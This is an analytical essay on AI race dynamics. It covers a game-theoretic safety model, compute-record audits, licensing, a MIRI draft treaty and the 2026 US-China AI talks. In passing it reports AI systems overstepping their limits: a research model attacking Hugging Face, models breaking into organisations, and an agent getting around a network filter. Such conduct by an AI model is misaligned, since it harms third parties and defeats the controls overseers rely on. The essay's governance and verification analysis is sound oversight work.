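The simplest version assumes that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same $s$, and each has a $1/n$ chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning goes up by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of letting another team win is worth $se$ to it, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But in the $1/n$ of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now less safe, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The teams stop cutting when the two are equal:

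$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. When no team knows how capable it or its rivals are, each chooses a safety level of $s = \mu/(ne)$, where $n$ is the number of teams, $e$ is how much each team dislikes a rival winning, and $\mu$ is how much capability matters, relative to cutting safety, in deciding who wins. If this is more than 1, all the teams choose complete safety. More teams mean a lower $s$, because with many teams each one would probably lose anyway, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

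Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know only their own capability, and when they know every team's. The table applies their formulas with $\mu = 2$.

| What each team knows | Two teams, $e = 1$ | Five teams, $e = 1$ | Five teams, $e = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

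*Chance that the race ends in disaster*

Knowing rivals' progress can raise the risk because a leader that sees a close competitor has to hurry. Suppose the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by $\Delta$ and its safety level is $s$. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$. Winning that way would be worth about $s - \Delta$ to the runner-up, whereas letting the leader win would be worth $s(1-e)$, where $e$ is the enmity between the teams. These are equal when $s = \Delta/e$. At any higher level of safety, the runner-up would gain by overtaking, so the leader goes no higher. If the gap is 0.1 and enmity is 1, the leader takes only a tenth of the possible precautions. A leader that didn't know how close the other team was would not cut its safety to match the gap.

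Both results have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take risks. If skill matters a lot, adding teams makes it more likely that at least one will be strong enough to win safely. With $\mu = 6$ and $e = 0.5$, the risk falls from about 2% with two teams to 0.5% with five. When enmity is low and skill matters little, public information can be safer than private information.

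Nobody has measured $\mu$ or $e$ for frontier AI, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also covers one race with one winner, while real developers release new systems every few months and several can make money at once. It assumes that every precaution slows a team down, but a commenter on the LessWrong page *ai arms race* points out that a team may need some safety to make a system that works. The same commenter suggests adding a government regulator to the model.

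### The race under audits

The model can easily include a regulator that forces every team to meet the same minimum level of safety. Five teams with $e = 1$ and $\mu = 2$ that don't know anyone's capability would choose $s = 0.4$ if left alone, so each would have an 8% chance of winning safely (a fifth of 40%). If all of them had to take full precautions, each would have a 20% chance. The most capable team would still win, because the rule would slow everyone down equally. Developers that ask for compulsory rules may therefore be sincere, even if they would cut corners without them.

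Audits could provide the evidence for such a rule, but they could also make the race worse by revealing each company's progress. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as a year earlier informed the public, but it was presumably useful to OpenAI and Google too. An auditor could reduce this danger by publishing whether a company kept to its precautions and giving its progress figures only to a regulator. In the model, teams learn about one another's capability, not their precautions, and a developer that knew its rivals were being careful might feel safer slowing down. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can hinder the trust that an agreement needs.

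### Spreading compute and gathering it

In this model, spreading compute among more companies would usually raise the risk. New developers near the frontier would add to $n$ and probably narrow the gap between the leader and the runner-up. Separating Google's cloud business from its AI business would not necessarily have this effect, because DeepMind would still be one developer. A small public cloud would not necessarily raise the risk either. When every team can see the others' capability, the risk depends only on the top two teams, so adding a university laboratory far behind them does not affect it.

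Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. A single owner of all frontier compute would have no competitors, and so no reason in their model to cut precautions. A real owner might still be careless or want results before an election, and there would be no competing team to learn from.

Merging the American companies would also leave China in the race. Suppose five companies become two national projects, and each team knows only its own capability. With $\mu = 2$ and an enmity of 1 between the two countries, the risk is 33%. That is lower than the 44% risk from five companies with an enmity of 0.5, but more than three times the 10% risk if the companies' enmity was 0.2. Whether concentrating compute reduces the risk therefore depends on how much more governments fear each other than companies do. The EA Forum's *ai race* adds that a race between governments could make war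 between great powers more likely.

A public owner would answer to voters instead of shareholders, which could weaken the pressure for revenue. But Sanders' fund would pay Americans 5% of its value each year, so voters would have a direct interest in high share prices. National rivalry would probably intensify, because the officials responsible for outcompeting other countries would also run the laboratory.

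The Manhattan Project is a discouraging example. The United States government built the atomic bomb largely from fear that Germany would have one first. By late 1944 American investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the project continued. The United States was still at war with Japan, so the case isn't a clean test, but it shows that a public project can continue after the threat that justified it is gone.

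The governments of 2026 have also shown little interest in slowing down. Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, and Alberto reports that China's state-run *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect American dominance. A public owner appointed by either government would need a very good reason to be more cautious than that government. The most plausible reason is an agreement with the other government that both could verify.

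Export controls also affect this calculation because they could lengthen the American lead over Chinese models, which Amodei says is rarely more than six to 12 months. A longer lead would let American developers slow down without falling behind China, which is one reason he supports the controls, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But it would not make them slow down. An American company's closest rival is usually another American company, and controls on China don't widen the gap between the two.

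### Restraint in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. The earlier version promised to pause development if the company could not provide adequate safeguards. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to the news site Semafor. The model would predict this, since the size of a leader's lead limits how much safety it can maintain. The change also shows that a company's promise is a weak constraint when the company can rewrite it.

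In August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it had paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during faulty tests, stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around a network filter, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, that model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

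These pauses cost money and no law required them, so competitive pressure doesn't always prevail. But both companies acted after something had gone wrong, when officials and journalists were watching closely, and they kept selling the models they had already released. Punto Informatico observes that Anthropic and its competitors went on announcing more powerful models that autumn. The pauses show that a visible accident can briefly override competitive pressure, but not that a company would stop for a danger that hadn't yet materialised.

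Amodei's September essay is useful evidence because he runs a company that was arguably in the lead. He wrote that commercial incentives could drive "a race to the bottom" and proposed three steps. Anthropic took the first one, embedded evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and the third was coordination with authoritarian governments. He said that some useful kinds of agreement between companies would be legally difficult without government help. (American competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products.)

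Anthropic could adopt a form of audit on its own, but it needed other companies or governments for the steps that would directly slow the race. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan. Karpf thinks the public should not let Amodei or his industry set the pace, and notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote the essay.

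On November 30 Anthropic went further, delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. If Anthropic's lead was about three months, the company was giving up nearly half of it. The delay fits the February policy, which allowed a pause when the company was ahead. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the decision came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community, so Anthropic may also have wanted to recover some goodwill.

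Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% that day. This is evidence against the idea that investors always punish caution, but it covers only one day's trading in a company that had been public for less than two weeks. Investors may have been reacting to something else, or may have concluded that Anthropic was far enough ahead to wait. They might have reacted very differently to a company in second place.

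Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period on its own. He calls such measures experiments, not permanent commitments. He also warns against trusting large technology companies' self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone. His preferred remedy is for a qualified agency to set capability thresholds and for regulators to block any model that passes one without a matching improvement in safety. This plan would not cap compute or change who owns the chips or the companies, but it would stop any developer from gaining a lead by skipping the wait.

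## How would audits and compute controls work together?

An ordinary audit would be a poor way to check the waiting period that Amodei wants. A developer that ran jobs with its new model before the period ended could leave them out of the documents it gave the auditor. But the jobs would still have used chips, and if the chips were rented, the cloud company would have its own record. An auditor can use compute records to decide what to ask about, and then find out what the computing was for.

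Governments could combine the two strategies in at least three ways. Auditors could examine compute records, a regulator could let only audited developers use very large amounts of compute, or states could agree to limit training and check each other's compliance.

### Auditing the compute records

Brundage and colleagues include compute allocation in the non-public information that auditors should see. An auditor could use it much as an accountant uses a company's books:

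1. List the chips, and compare the list with cloud contracts, invoices and a count at some of the sites.
2. Multiply the chips by the hours in the period to get the chip-hours available.
3. Subtract the hours spent serving customers or standing idle.
4. Convert the remaining chip-hours into operations, using the chips' utilisation (the share of their peak speed that they actually reached).
5. Compare the result with the training and experiments that the developer declared.
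6. Search the job logs for the source of any gap.

Take a developer with 150,000 H100s over 90 days, or 324 million chip-hours. Its records show 140 million hours of serving customers and 34 million idle, which leaves 150 million for training and research. Counters on the chips show 40% utilisation, and an H100's peak is about 10^15 operations a second, so the total is

$$1.5\times10^{8} \times 3{,}600 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \approx 2.16\times10^{26}$$

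The developer declared only 1.5 × 10^26, so 6.6 × 10^25 operations are missing from its account.

Much of this may have an innocent explanation. Developers often estimate training compute as $6ND$, which counts only the operations the model strictly needs. To save memory, they may discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, which can increase the number of operations by as much as a third. If this developer did so throughout, the chips would have performed 2.0 × 10^26 operations for the declared work. That still leaves 1.6 × 10^25 operations unexplained, which is more than the EU's threshold and about what 5,100 chips would perform running for the whole 90 days.

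The auditor would then check the job logs to see what those chips were doing. A single job that ran on thousands of linked chips for weeks and regularly saved model parameters would probably be a training run. Thousands of short jobs that ended in errors would more likely be debugging.

The result depends heavily on utilisation. If the chips had averaged 28%, the total would have been 1.5 × 10^26, with no gap. An auditor therefore needs measurements of utilisation, preferably from equipment the developer can't alter. A dishonest developer could also label secret training as inference for customers. Producing a token takes about $2N$ operations, so the auditor can estimate from customers' bills how much computing that inference should have taken. Utilisation varies widely in inference, so this estimate is rough and would expose only a large false entry.

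Even with good compute records, a developer could hide a training run in a very large fleet of chips. One per cent of the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025 could perform about 2.2 × 10^26 operations in a year. To catch a run of that size, auditors would need to check individual chips at random as well as checking the totals.

The records also contain no information about chips missing from the list, and very little about what a model learned. Two training jobs of the same size look alike in the logs even if one trained a model to write poetry and the other trained it to break into computers. The logs alone would not have predicted that OpenAI's unreleased research model would attack Hugging Face, but an auditor who traced the chips behind the model could have asked to test it before the attack.

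### Making compute depend on an audit

A government could go further and grant licences for large training runs only to developers that had passed an audit.

The auditor can't examine a model that doesn't exist yet, so the licence would depend on the developer's security, safeguards, record with earlier models and plan for testing the new one. The law would also have to set the standard for passing. If the only standard were the developer's own framework, as in Illinois, a company could get a licence by promising very little.

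A regulator could give each approved run a number and a maximum amount of compute. Cloud companies would ask for the number before supplying a large block of chips and report the chip-hours used under it. The regulator could add up these reports to track a run split among several suppliers. At developers that own their chips, outside inspectors would have to check the run numbers and report the chip-hours.

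If the developer exceeded the maximum compute allowed or failed a later audit, the regulator could order the supplier to stop the run. The developer could keep serving customers with older models, but it would need a quick way to appeal to judges who could see confidential evidence. The law could set a deadline for each decision and specify what happens if the regulator misses it. Automatic approval would favour developers, and automatic refusal would let a slow regulator stop a run without giving a reason.

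The danger is that only established companies could comply. The audit fee is small compared with the cost of a frontier run, but waiting is expensive. The draft agreement discussed below prices 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 100,000 would cost about $3.1 billion. If the chips last five years, leaving them idle for 90 days wastes about $150 million. OpenAI could use its chips to serve customers while it waited, but a new company might have no customers. It would also have no track record and would compete with OpenAI for the few qualified auditors.

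A regulator could reduce this advantage by paying for newcomers' audits, reserving auditors' time for them, or approving developers for a year instead of approving each training run. Making audits easier for newcomers would be riskier, since a reckless company could present itself as a newcomer.

Parts of a combined system may be in place soon. On December 3, 2026, the companies that signed the White House Accord promised to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes the White House. Nvidia also signed, and could in theory refuse to supply chips to a developer that failed its audit. But competitors that agreed to cut off another company would risk breaking competition law.

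### A draft treaty and an open letter

A national licence can't bind a foreign developer, so some proposals would have states jointly limit training. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of such an agreement, modelled partly on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

A more detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit whose leaders argue that AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the American states' threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.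 People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Running at 40% of their 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and almost five years to reach 10^24. Governments would use sales records, power data, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and short-notice inspections to look for existing chips.

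Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Bookkeeping would not work at limits this low, because the fleet OpenAI used at the end of 2025 could perform 10^24 operations in 24 minutes. Scher and colleagues don't trust remote checks yet either. An owner could refuse to install the software update that a check depended on.

The coalition would first respond to a breach with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, its members could use other means to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues point to past interventions against states that broke arms-control agreements. They acknowledge that the threat may not always work, and that leaders may one day have to choose between tolerating the risk of a secret project and abandoning the agreement.

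The draft would also restrict research, because if training methods become three times more efficient each year, in three years a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP could match one that takes 2.7 × 10^25 today. Inspectors would interview researchers and check that the medium-sized runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted work, so governments could plausibly keep track of them. But ideas are much easier to hide than data centres, so the research restrictions are probably the weakest part of the plan.

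"Pacing the Frontier", the open letter that AI company employees published on July 28, 2026, asks for much less. It urges the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). These tools would make it possible to slow development if necessary, Nolan explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counts 1,224 signatories and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

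| | MIRI draft, November 2025 | "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, possibly for decades | A slowdown only if it becomes necessary |
| Inspections | Continuous access to monitored sites | An international effort to develop suitable tools |
| Chip monitoring | All groups larger than 16 H100s | Depends on the tools developed |
| Response to breaches | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | A matter for a later agreement |

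The two proposals are compatible up to a point, since MIRI's draft includes a staged version that begins with transparency and confidence-building. They differ over when to stop. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous, and that chips will be harder to track if governments wait. A government that thinks the danger is remote could support the letter but would have little reason to accept the costs acknowledged in the draft, including lost benefits from AI, the loss of America's lead and possible leaks of secrets through inspections.

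### Which checks are ready?

Papers on verification mostly agree that inspectors could do a lot now if governments gave them enough access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* emphasises that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes several independent layers of verification, so that inspectors could combine features inside the chips, separate devices attached to them and reports from staff. Engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested some of these layers.

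| What inspectors need to know | What they could use now | What needs years of work |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips exist | Sales records, visits to known sites | Cheap identifiers that nobody can forge |
| Whether the chips have moved | Repeat visits, seals, cameras | Location signals that resist a determined state |
| Whether a site is training a model | Inspectors on site, usage records, network traffic | Tamper-resistant monitors that both sides trust |
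| Whether a run followed the rules | Access to the code and logs, repeating small parts of the run | Proof of training that keeps the developer's secrets |
| Whether anyone is doing banned research | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | No technical method is close |

The methods available now expose the most secrets. The United States would be letting Chinese inspectors into the buildings where its companies train their best models, and China would be letting American inspectors into its own. Better hardware could reduce the exposure, but engineers would need years to design it, let both sides test it for weaknesses, and install enough of it.

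### Checking OpenAI's pause

No law required OpenAI to let anyone verify its September 2026 pause in training its most capable models, even though verifying a pause at one cooperative company should be much easier than verifying a treaty.

An outsider would first have needed a precise statement of what had stopped, because "most capable models" might not include a smaller model that OpenAI was using to test ideas for the next large one. The outsider would also have needed a list of every supplier that rents chips to OpenAI, and usage records from each.

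Job logs would have been more useful than power use for checking whether training had stopped, since ending a large training run on text would have freed thousands of linked chips at once. Power use might have barely changed, because OpenAI could have switched the idle chips to serving customers.

Reinforcement learning is much harder to rule out, because it looks like running models for customers and can be very small. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's fleet used as many chip-hours in about five minutes as DeepSeek needed to turn V3 into R1, so usage totals could never exclude a job of that size.

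An outsider could have recorded a hash of each paused model's parameters on the first day and checked it again at the end. A matching hash would show that the stored file hadn't changed, but someone could still have trained a copy. To look for copies, the outsider would have needed to search OpenAI's storage, read its job logs, and interview staff in private. An embedded evaluator with that access from the first day could have reported with reasonable confidence that no large training run took place, but even they couldn't have ruled out a small secret one. Someone who arrived after the pause would have had to rely mostly on logs that OpenAI kept.

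### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

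Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the US and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

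After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI without giving details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

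*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave November 27 as the date of the next dialogue. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami on December 14 and 15, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). By early December the two governments had announced no training limits or inspections. The incident channel could still be useful, since a government that learned of a runaway swarm of agents could warn the other before the other mistook the attack for a deliberate one. The channel is also close to the first stage of MIRI's plan, although the Trump administration has given no sign of wanting the later stages.

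### The case against combining them

If audits were combined with compute controls, so that a favourable report unlocked billions of dollars' worth of chips, developers would have a much stronger reason to pressure their auditors. Auditors in Gujarat gave in to pressure for very small fees. A regulator that relied on the same report to grant the chip licence might then repeat the auditor's mistake, and two safeguards that seemed independent would fail together.

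The regulator's files would also be more useful to a spy, because they would list the weaknesses each auditor had found alongside the company's compute records.

Delay is a more certain drawback of licensing. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to review most new drugs in about ten months, which is longer than Chinese models lag behind American ones on average. A similar wait for AI licences would apply to domestic competitors but not foreign ones. Slow licensing could also delay work that makes models safer, unless the law exempted it.

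The most serious objection is that one regulator could decide who passes an audit, who gets compute and whose training must stop. MIRI's draft would extend these powers to tracking researchers and restricting what they study. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger of authoritarian abuse, but argue that without an agreement perhaps one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. That argument is strong only for someone who already thinks superintelligence is likely soon. A government worried mainly about cyberattacks would risk much less by requiring audits and taking only a narrow power to stop a training run.

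A legislature could divide the powers, with one body accrediting auditors, another granting licences and a court hearing appeals. Each division would make abuse harder and the process slower. If the audit, the licence and an appeal took 30 days each, a developer could be delayed by 90 days, about as long as Anthropic's lead over its nearest competitor. The three bodies could do little of this work in parallel, because the licence depends on the audit and the appeal on the licence decision.
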